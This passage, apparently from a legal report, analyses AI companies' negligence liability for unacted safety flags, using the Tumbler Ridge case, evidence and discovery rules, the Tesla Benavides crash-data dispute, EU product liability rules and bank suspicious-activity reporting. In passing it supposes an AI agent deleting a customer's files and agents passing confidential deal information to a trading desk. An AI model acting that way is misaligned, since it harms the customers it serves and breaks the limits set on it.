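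The main reason for caution is that a company may demand more of its staff than the law does. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a wet floor relied on the store's safety manual. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury it could treat the manual as evidence of what ordinary care meant, because the legal standard is objective and does not depend on Wal-Mart's own opinion of ordinary care.

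Since a whole industry cannot set its own standard, a single company cannot protect itself with a lax rule. Even if OpenAI's reviewers applied the company's referral threshold correctly in the Tumbler Ridge case, the threshold may have been unreasonable.

A company's breach of its own rule is strongest as evidence when the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that followed. If a company requires a second reviewer for every threat of violence and a flagged user attacks someone after only one review, the missing review is directly relevant, whereas a missed deadline for filling in a form usually would not be. The claimant should also show why the company adopted the rule, because a memo explaining that single reviewers miss one real threat in five is much better evidence than the rule alone.

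Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system's safeguards as a proxy for its developer's standard of care. This helps courts judge whether the developer built a sensible system, but it is less useful when the safeguards worked and a person ignored the result, as the Tumbler Ridge claimants allege.

### What is a recorded reason worth?

A written reason for taking no action can be very valuable to the defence because the reviewer wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court accepted that a therapist who exercises reasonable professional judgment is not negligent merely because that judgment later proves wrong. A content reviewer may not get the same deference as a clinician, but the court's reasoning should still help a reviewer who made a considered decision.

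Psychiatrists are used to this kind of record-keeping. MDedge, a medical website, discusses a psychiatrist who observed a patient in hospital for five days before discharge and could apparently document that the patient was not dangerous. Current Psychiatry (2006) advises clinicians to base such judgments on all the available information, including past violence, access to weapons and substance abuse. An AI company has much less information, but a reviewer can still record what they checked.

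A note on the invented user who writes about attacking a former workplace might read only "closed, below threshold". A more detailed note might read "read all 40 messages; user is drafting a crime novel and posted two earlier chapters; no mention of a real employer or a weapon; check again in seven days". The detailed note gives a court reasons to think that the probability of harm looked low. It also creates an obligation in practice, because a company that skips the seven-day check will have to explain why.

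A recorded reason can also hurt the company if it shows that the company put publicity ahead of safety, or if the same reason appears on thousands of cases that were each closed within seconds, which would suggest that nobody was exercising judgment.

### Would a better response have prevented the harm?

The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, so the court must imagine what would have happened if the company had acted properly. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand found that the absent attendant could not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, because the tug's workers would have ignored any protest. The attendant would, however, have seen the leak and called for help, so the absence was a cause of the sinking but not of the earlier damage.

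Causation is often easier to prove when the danger comes from the operator's own system. If an AI agent begins deleting a customer's files at noon and the company ignores the alert until six, the log can show which files a prompt shutdown would have saved. If a careful company would have needed 30 minutes to respond, this company would not be liable for failing to prevent the first half-hour of damage, though it might still be liable for that damage on another ground, such as careless design.

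A referral to the police is much harder to assess because several other people have to act. The police must identify the user and take the report seriously, they must find a lawful way to intervene, and the intervention must still be effective on the day of the attack. Suppose these three steps have chances of 90, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the previous steps succeeded. The chance that the referral would have prevented the attack is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent. The claim would fail even though each step was more likely than not to succeed.

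*Tarasoff* itself is a warning against assuming that referrals work, since the campus police knew of the threat and still released Poddar.

The evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* suggests how claimants might prove their case. The court heard that other tugs had sheltered after receiving an earlier, milder forecast, and one of the two masters testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report. The other master agreed, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Police officers could testify about what they would have done with a tip from OpenAI. They should see the words the company would have sent, and the court should compare their answers with how the force handled similar tips at the time.

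In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attacker's second account suggests that another ban would probably have achieved little. She had already evaded one ban, and according to OpenAI she was considering another company's chatbot. This helps OpenAI if the claimants complain only that it failed to detect the new account, but it also supports an argument that a careful company would have seen a ban as inadequate and called the police.

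Detecting the second account would also have given the company new information. In the invented example, 72 real planners and about 1,000 harmless users remain after review, so a user in this group has a 6.7 per cent chance of being a real planner. If the company bans them all and real planners are five times as likely to return under another name, that chance rises to about 26 per cent for a user who returns. That would make a referral easier to justify, but the claimants would still have to show that it could have reached the police in time and led them to act.

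### The attacker's responsibility

A defendant can argue that someone else's deliberate crime was the true cause of the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the crime was extraordinary and the defendant had no reason to expect it. The Restatement (Second) of Torts § 449 rejects the argument when the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant negligent. If a company ignores a flag for planned violence, the violence is the harm that a proper response was supposed to prevent.

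A long delay between an unanswered warning and the harm might make the connection too remote for liability. *Psychiatric Malpractice Case Analysis* describes Williamson, a patient who stopped taking antipsychotic medication shortly after his last session with a Dr Liptzin. His delusions returned eight months later, and he then killed two people. Williamson sued Liptzin and a jury awarded him $500,000, but a North Carolina appeals court overturned the verdict in 2000 because Liptzin could not reasonably have foreseen the violence.

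The interval in Tumbler Ridge was also about eight months, so the case may help OpenAI. But the claimants there are victims rather than the attacker, and they say reviewers recognised a threat at the time. *Current Psychiatry* notes that some psychiatrists have been held liable for violence that occurred five months to two years after a threat. It adds that "imminent" can refer to a patient's potential for violence rather than the passage of time. That reading is a problem for OpenAI, which relied on imminence when it decided against a referral.

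Another possible defense, that the attacker broke the chain of causation by evading OpenAI's ban, would be difficult to sustain. The company had a system for catching banned users who return, so it expected some of them to try, and the evasion was hardly extraordinary. The system's failure doesn't prove that the company was careless.

Even if the attacker's crime does not defeat the claim, it can greatly reduce the damages. In California, each defendant pays for losses such as grief and pain only in proportion to its fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar, 20 per cent to the bar and 5 per cent to the customer. The appeal court limited the bar's liability for these losses to 20 per cent. A similar division in an AI case would leave victims without most of this money, since an attacker is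 often dead or has no assets.

### Claims for a lost chance

The Hand formula and the causation test can lead to opposite results for the same flag. In the invented example, failing to refer a reviewed case was clearly careless because the expected benefit of a referral was about thirteen times its burden. But a referral would have stopped only 40 per cent of the attacks. A victim's family could therefore prove breach and still lose, because the attack would more likely than not have happened anyway. If every case had the same odds, the company would never pay damages for this kind of carelessness.

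Some American states avoid a similar result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died either way, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury. Courts that accept the theory often multiply the full damages by the lost chance. Under that rule, if a family's loss is worth $10 million and a referral had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it, the company would pay $4 million.

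The theory would probably not help the Tumbler Ridge families. A California appeal court rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), another case about a late cancer diagnosis, and Canadian common-law courts have generally refused it in medical negligence cases. A lost chance is also much harder to calculate for a police referral. Doctors have survival statistics for thousands of comparable patients, but attacks after a flagged conversation are rare and police responses vary a lot, so a figure of 40 per cent might be little more than a guess.

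When a company misses more than one opportunity, the claimants may not need the theory. Suppose a careful company would have made a referral when it banned the first account, with a 35 per cent chance of preventing the attack. If the attack remained a danger, the company would have found the second account and made another referral, with a 25 per cent chance of success. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one referral would have worked is 1 − (0.65 × 0.75), or about 51 per cent, just enough to prove causation.

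The calculation is weak because it assumes the two reports are independent. Police who dismissed the first report might dismiss the second for the same reasons, which would bring the combined probability below half. They might instead take the second report more seriously because the user had returned after a ban. The claimants would also have to prove that missing the second account was careless in itself, since even a careful company may fail to recognise a banned user who signs up with new details.

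## How do the records reach a court, and what if they are missing?

Claimants must prove what the company knew and did, but the company holds most of the records that would show it. Court rules determine whether it must keep those records, when it must hand them over and how much of them a jury can see. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in a US federal court, so the federal rules apply. California's state courts, where the Raine and Doe cases are, have similar rules with a few important differences.

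### Keeping the log and handing it over

A party must preserve relevant records once it is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one. OpenAI should have expected lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge soon after the attack in February 2026. It is much less clear that the company should have expected one in June 2025, when it banned a user who had not yet hurt anyone. If it routinely deleted staff messages after 90 days, for example, the reviewers' discussion about calling the police could have been deleted that autumn without any breach of the duty.

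Once the duty to preserve records begins, the company should suspend automatic deletion and tell staff to keep what they have. Along with the user's messages and their scores, it should keep the version of the classifier that produced the scores, because a newer one might score the same conversation differently. It should also keep the threshold in force at the time and the emails in which staff discussed the case.

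Preserving records can conflict with users' privacy. Law360 (2025) reported that, in a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers, Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI in June 2025 to keep preserving ChatGPT logs despite its privacy objections.

In discovery, the next stage, each side can demand material that is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to the needs of the case. The publishers asked for 120 million chat logs and OpenAI offered 20 million. When Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale was "irreconcilable" with proportionality. Stein upheld the order. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing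 protective order.

A negligence claimant mainly needs the records of one account, so an operator will struggle to argue that the request is too large. But the claimant may also want to know how many other accounts had similar scores and what happened in those cases. The operator may want the same figures to show how often its past flags proved false. If the operator uses those figures at trial, it can hardly refuse to let the claimant check them.

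The operator must also produce records in a usable form. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents and then supplying them in a format "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". A spreadsheet of scores with no key to the categories might cause similar trouble.

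Regulators can demand records too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Getting the log into evidence

Claimants who have obtained a log still need the judge to admit it as evidence. They must first authenticate it, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. This is usually easy when the company produced the log from its own servers, and a written certificate from someone who knows the system can often replace a live witness. Jane Doe's screenshot of a conversation title would need more support, because it came from the man she accuses.

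Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. There are many exceptions, and whether a court admits a record often depends on which party offers it.

| Record | If the claimant offers it | If the company offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | Not hearsay, because no person made the statement | The same |
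| Reviewer's note from the time | Not hearsay, because an employee wrote it about their own work | Hearsay, but the business-records exception usually covers it |
| Warning from an outsider, such as Doe's report | Not hearsay if it shows only that the company received a warning | Rarely helpful to the company |
| Memo written after the harm | Usually admissible as an employee's statement, unless it is privileged | Hearsay, and a judge may find that the company wrote it for the lawsuit |

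The business-records exception covers a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude the record if the circumstances suggest it is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its engineer gave after a collision. The Supreme Court refused because the statement's main use was in litigation rather than in running trains. A reviewer's note from June 2025 would probably qualify, while an account of the same decision that OpenAI prepared after the attack probably would not. This is another reason for reviewers to write down why they are closing a case when they close it.

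A claimant can use a flag to show notice even if the flag was wrong. Doe could offer her report of 13 November to prove that OpenAI had received a specific warning about a named user, but she would need other evidence, such as her own testimony, to prove that he was stalking her.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal 2019 crash of a car using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, shows how a judge may handle this kind of evidence. The claimants wanted jurors to hear about other Autopilot accidents. According to Tesla's motion for a new trial (Tesla, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom let in a group of accidents from a federal regulator's report only to show that the company knew of them, and told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla objected that earlier accidents must be substantially similar to the one in the case, even when they are used only to show what the company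 knew. An AI company could make the same objection to evidence of flags on other users' accounts.

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. This rule is unlikely to help companies much. In the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, a pre-trial ruling in *Benavides* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Bloom quoted an earlier decision calling exclusion "an extraordinary remedy" that judges should use sparingly. If an operator objected that jurors would misread a classifier's score, a judge would probably admit the score anyway and let the operator explain the classifier's error rate.

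### Internal investigations and legal privilege

A company will usually investigate after one of its users carries out an attack, and its report may be the clearest account of how staff handled the flag. Two protections might keep the report from the claimants. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to information that employees below senior management had given to the company's lawyers. The work-product rule covers documents a party prepared because it expected litigation, although the other side can sometimes obtain the factual parts if it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable alternative.

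These protections do not cover the underlying facts. The Tumbler Ridge claimants can question a reviewer under oath about what the reviewer read and recommended, even if the reviewer has already told OpenAI's lawyers. The log and the review notes are also hard to withhold, because the company made them to run its service. Copying a lawyer into a routine email does not make the email privileged. If an in-house lawyer advised OpenAI in June 2025 on whether it could lawfully report the account to the Canadian police, that advice is probably privileged. However, the company would generally have to disclose the advice if it relied on it in its defence.

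Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always protect their report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to find the cause. A federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit, and had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. An AI company that studies every serious incident as part of its safety programme would face the same difficulty.

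### Can the claimants use OpenAI's new referral rule?

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police under its revised protocol. Jurors might well take this as an admission that the first decision was wrong. The hearsay rule does not exclude the statement, since O'Leary was speaking for the company, but Rule 407 may.

Rule 407 applies when someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely. It bars using the measure as evidence of negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangers. A later repair is also weak evidence of fault, because people often learn from an accident something they could not reasonably have known before.

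The rule still allows the new protocol as evidence for some purposes. If OpenAI disputed that it could have run a looser referral policy in 2025, the claimants could use the protocol to show that this was feasible, though OpenAI can prevent that by conceding the point. The claimants might also use it to challenge a witness who testified that the old criteria were as safe as any company could make them. The rule limits evidence at trial but not discovery, so the claimants can still ask for the drafts and emails behind the change.

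Whether Rule 407 covers O'Leary's statement is arguable, partly because the rule applies only to measures taken after the injury. She wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come after the June 2025 decision but before the attack, in which case Rule 407 would not protect them.

That timing would also help the claimants argue that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI would have adopted a looser test before anyone had died, while it still had the record of an account that met it. The claimants could ask why nobody applied the new test to users whom the company had recently banned for violence. OpenAI could reply that a careful company need not reopen every closed case when its criteria change. That is a reasonable objection to rechecking every flag, but less so to rechecking a small group of bans.

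The other difficulty is that a statement about an old case may not be a "measure". In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to extend Rule 407 to a manufacturer's stress test after a crash, because the test analysed the accident and did not repair anything. The claimants could argue that O'Leary was likewise analysing the June decision. But OpenAI has a good argument that jurors could hardly hear her conclusion without learning that the company had changed its protocol, and Rule 407 protects that change.

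The Raine family may have an easier time in state court. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines could therefore try to use later changes to ChatGPT as evidence that the earlier version was defective.

In spring 2026, Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, The Canadian Press reports. His apology is a separate problem for the company because Rule 407 does not cover it, since an apology isn't a safety measure. British Columbia's Apology Act would stop the claimants from using the apology to prove fault, which gives OpenAI another reason to prefer that province's courts.

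### The order to unseal the attacker's chats

Court filings in the United States are generally public. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs sealed, and she refused on 3 December 2026. She held that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She wrote that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

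OpenAI gave three main grounds, and Corley rejected each of them.

- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for the logs to stay sealed.
- **British Columbia's privacy law.** OpenAI had made only a "vague reference" to it. Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government opposed sealing.
- **The US Stored Communications Act.** This law restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

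The last finding could matter in other cases because courts have generally read the Act as preventing the providers it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, even under a subpoena. If the Act did cover ChatGPT, a family might need another way to obtain the conversations of a user who had harmed them. Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, so a company with a better argument could raise the issue again.

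The judge allowed narrow redactions that the claimants had requested. The main one covers "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, and she gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrowly tailored proposal for keeping those passages under seal. She refused the claimants' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT answered such prompts is central to the claims. She set 8 December as the release date for the rest.

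The order does not decide what a jury will see. The chats should show what the attacker wrote and how ChatGPT replied, which would help test OpenAI's claim that it saw no credible and imminent planning. They are unlikely to show whether two reviewers recommended calling the police, since staff would have recorded that elsewhere.

### Lost records

A party commits spoliation when it destroys or fails to keep evidence it had a duty to preserve. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court act if the party should have kept the records for a lawsuit, the records were lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and other discovery cannot replace them.

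The penalty then depends on harm and intent. If the loss damaged the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that damage, such as letting the claimants tell jurors about the missing records. If the party that lost the records meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party.

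The standard for preserving records is fairly forgiving. In *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*, Grewal (2016) wrote that the preservation rules "do not demand perfection". A car dealership had discarded its old emails when it changed providers. He agreed that it deserved a sanction but refused the one Chrysler had proposed. Before an amendment in 2015, some federal courts had let jurors assume the worst about records lost merely through carelessness. Large companies responded by spending heavily to keep almost everything, and the amendment was meant to relieve them of that burden.

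In a later suit against the retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the claimant's case. But the court found no intent, so it could impose only the milder measures.

By contrast, AllRide, a self-driving start-up accused of stealing trade secrets, lost its whole case, as described in Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). It had kept deleting emails more than 90 days old after the suit began, and had moved staff to an app with disappearing messages.

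OpenAI faces such an accusation in the copyright litigation. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked a judge to sanction the company for deleting ChatGPT logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. The accusation concerns copyright evidence rather than safety flags, but a claimant who found records missing in their own case would probably mention it.

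Rule 37(e) does not help a claimant when the operator never made a record. If the operator's software discards low scores without saving them, the operator has not lost anything it had a duty to preserve. The claimant can still argue that failing to keep such records was careless in itself, or that a statute required them.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

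The car's computer packaged its sensor data into a "snapshot" and sent it to Tesla within moments. The computer then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. The claimants began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, found no snapshot, and maintained that it had never received one.

In 2024 the claimants recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

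The claimants asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused both requests in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She wrote that Tesla could have searched more carefully, but that the evidence did not show it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. The claimants also had everything they needed three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its negligence had caused them, including their lawyers' and experts' fees.

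The court in Bloom applied the part of Rule 37 that covers disobedience of discovery orders, not Rule 37(e), which concerns information that is permanently lost. The data in Bloom had survived, although the case is often described as one about destroyed evidence. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computer away, the claimants might never have learned that the snapshot existed, and the court would have had nothing to sanction.

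Both sides claimed the data helped them. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 miles per hour. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The claimants' lawyer said it showed the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The claimants also said separate radar data would show the car detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. As in the Tempe crash, the log mattered because a second or two could change who seemed to be at fault.

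In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the award partly on the dispute over the data, and said in its motion that three witnesses testified about nothing else. Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but she let the claimants argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. One of their experts told the press that she thought jurors had punished Tesla for a cover-up. We cannot know whether she was right, since jurors do not have to explain a verdict. But if even a small part of the award was due to the dispute, the dispute cost Tesla far more than the formal sanction did.

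Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when business groups filed a brief supporting the company (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

### Disclosure under the EU's new product liability rules

Courts in much of continental Europe have no equivalent of broad American discovery, so an injured person may never see the company's log. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly addresses this problem. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product kills or injures someone or causes individuals certain other losses, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

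A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the company has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can then presume part of the claim in several situations:

- It presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
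- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what remains to be proved is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a man in Lyon is injured after a chatbot encourages him to hurt himself, and his claim is plausible. If the company refuses to disclose the flags on his account, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. An American judge would need to find intent before telling jurors to presume that a lost log was unfavorable to the company. But the European duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that had already deleted the log under an ordinary retention policy might argue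 that it had nothing to disclose.

The Directive suits a claim like the Raines' better than one like Tumbler Ridge. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may be a defective product, whereas a decision not to call the police is a failure by the people running the service. National law still governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed similar disclosure rules and presumptions for those claims in a separate AI Liability Directive, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

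The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. This cutoff will be hard to apply to chatbots because companies update them constantly. A substantial modification can count as a new product, so a major new model might come under the new rules while a minor fix to an old one would not.

Member states must also put the Directive into national law by that date. If a state misses the deadline, its residents are in a weaker position, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they could, but they might not be able to read a new presumption into it.

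### Can a complete log still leave the question open?

Even if a company keeps every record the law requires and produces them on time, a court may be unable to tell whether anyone could have acted on the flag. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that this is a general weakness of AI logs. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to have effective human oversight, but a log can meet the recording requirement without showing that the oversight worked.

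Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. He argues that a record can answer such a question only if it labels events in legally relevant terms, for example by identifying data as "protected". It must also show the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or where each piece of information came from.

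A bare log shows that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. In the invented case, it might show that a reviewer opened the conversation at 9.40 a.m. and closed it at 9.44. A court deciding whether the reviewer could have intervened also needs to know whether they had the power to contact the police and how long they had before the danger became unavoidable. Protecting the log against tampering does not add this information.

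The same problem arises when two entries look harmless on their own. Janssen imagines one AI agent that reads confidential information about a business deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed. A breach occurs only if the information passed from the first agent to the second, and a list of separate actions cannot show that. Similarly, in Doe's case, the August ban and her November report show no pattern unless OpenAI's records link them to the same man.

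Janssen claims only that these features are necessary, because a well-structured record can still be incomplete or dishonest. He accepts that the argument would be trivial if companies' logs already had both features. To test the argument, he proposes giving three panels of experts the same cases. The first panel would get a bare log, the second a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a fully labelled record. The argument would fail if the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relationships. He has published the design but no results.

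The argument is convincing about what a log can prove by itself, but a court has other sources. Staff manuals may show who was allowed to call the police, shift rosters may show how busy the reviewers were, and the reviewer can testify about what they understood. A log that fails Janssen's test may still be enough when a judge or jury reads it alongside this evidence. But witnesses forget or disagree, especially about a four-minute review months before anyone had a reason to remember it.

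## How do other industries treat recorded warnings?

Banks, airlines and hospitals had to record warnings long before chatbots existed, and American corporate law has rules for directors who ignore warnings. These fields differ in what people must write down, who has to act on it, what happens when nobody does, and which records stay out of lawsuits. Banking is the closest comparison, because banks also use software to flag customers who may be doing something illegal, and regulators have punished a bank for limiting its alerts to the number its staff could handle.

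### Banks and suspicious activity reports

When a bank's monitoring software raises an alert, an investigator reviews the account and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that makes them available to police forces and other agencies.

The federal rule, in eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, covers transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must report one if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" resembles constructive knowledge, so a bank can break the rule by failing to report a transaction flagged in an alert that nobody read. The bank has 30 days to report after detecting the facts,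 or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must also telephone the authorities immediately about urgent violations, such as ongoing money laundering.

A bank investigator who finds a payment odd and can't explain it has to report it. That threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, where reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning.

A bank must keep each suspicious activity report it files and the supporting documents for five years, but it doesn't have to record why it decided against filing one. FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators confirmed this in joint guidance, adding that if a bank chooses to record its reasons, a short statement is usually enough. According to Mondaq, a Treasury official had acknowledged the industry's complaint that examiners expected "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions. The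 guidance saves banks a lot of paperwork, but it also means they don't have to keep the record that would best explain why they didn't act on a signal.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is secret. A bank must refuse to produce one, or to reveal that it exists, even under a subpoena. This secrecy doesn't cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and other regulators wrote in a joint statement of September 2026 that such documents aren't covered even if a reader could deduce from them that the bank had filed a report (OCC, 2026). Internal notes about whether to file are harder to classify. In *Cotton v. PrivateBank* (2002), a federal judge in Illinois ruled that claimants can obtain documents a bank makes in the ordinary course of business, but not drafts and other papers that would reveal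 a SAR.

The law also protects a bank from being sued for making a report, even by a customer it wrongly reported. The statute's text, in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), gives no immunity against government enforcement actions or for failing to report. But courts have generally held that the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind these rules, gives private people no right to sue, so a fraud victim who thinks a bank ignored its alerts has to base a claim on a duty found elsewhere in the law. Regulators and prosecutors handle most enforcement.

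### The U.S. Bank case

In February 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company of U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, with two felonies. They agreed to defer the prosecution for two years if the company paid $528 million and admitted to a statement of facts. That statement, attached to the agreement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), describes in unusual detail what happened to the bank's alerts.

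U.S. Bank had monitored transactions since 2004 with a program called SearchSpace. Every month, one part of it scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the program to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of choosing a score and reviewing everything above it. The number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. Another part searched for specific suspicious patterns using 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

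Under a fixed quota, the threshold rises and falls with the amount of suspicious activity. If twice as many customers start behaving strangely, each needs a higher score to be reviewed.

The bank based its quotas on the size of its staff. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it had only 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In internal documents from as early as 2005, the bank acknowledged that the quotas were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item". In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

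The bank had a good idea of what it was missing because, from at least 2007, staff sampled transactions just below the cut-off and investigated them as if they had triggered an alert. By October 2009 they had tested 47 such transactions that year and filed SARs on 17. (The memo reporting this gave the rate as 26 per cent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent.) In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told the bank's anti-money-laundering officer that the SAR rates for four of the rules had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an overall average of 50 per cent.

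Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this reason knew that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The colleague who wrote the minutes knew the OCC could ask to see them, and he deliberately left out the main reason, which was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank wasn't going to deal with.

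A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly quota. Staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce roughly the same 500 alerts. The new officer emailed his concerns about gaps in the monitoring of Western Union transfers to the chief compliance officer, who dismissed them and criticised him for putting them in an email.

The bank later re-examined six months of transactions for each of the main failings, which produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports covering about $719 million. About 9 per cent of the new alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the tests, probably because the tests had sampled only transactions close to the cut-off, while the later review included transactions further below it and of other kinds. The tests still showed that the thresholds were too high, but they would have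 been a poor guide to how much the bank was missing overall.

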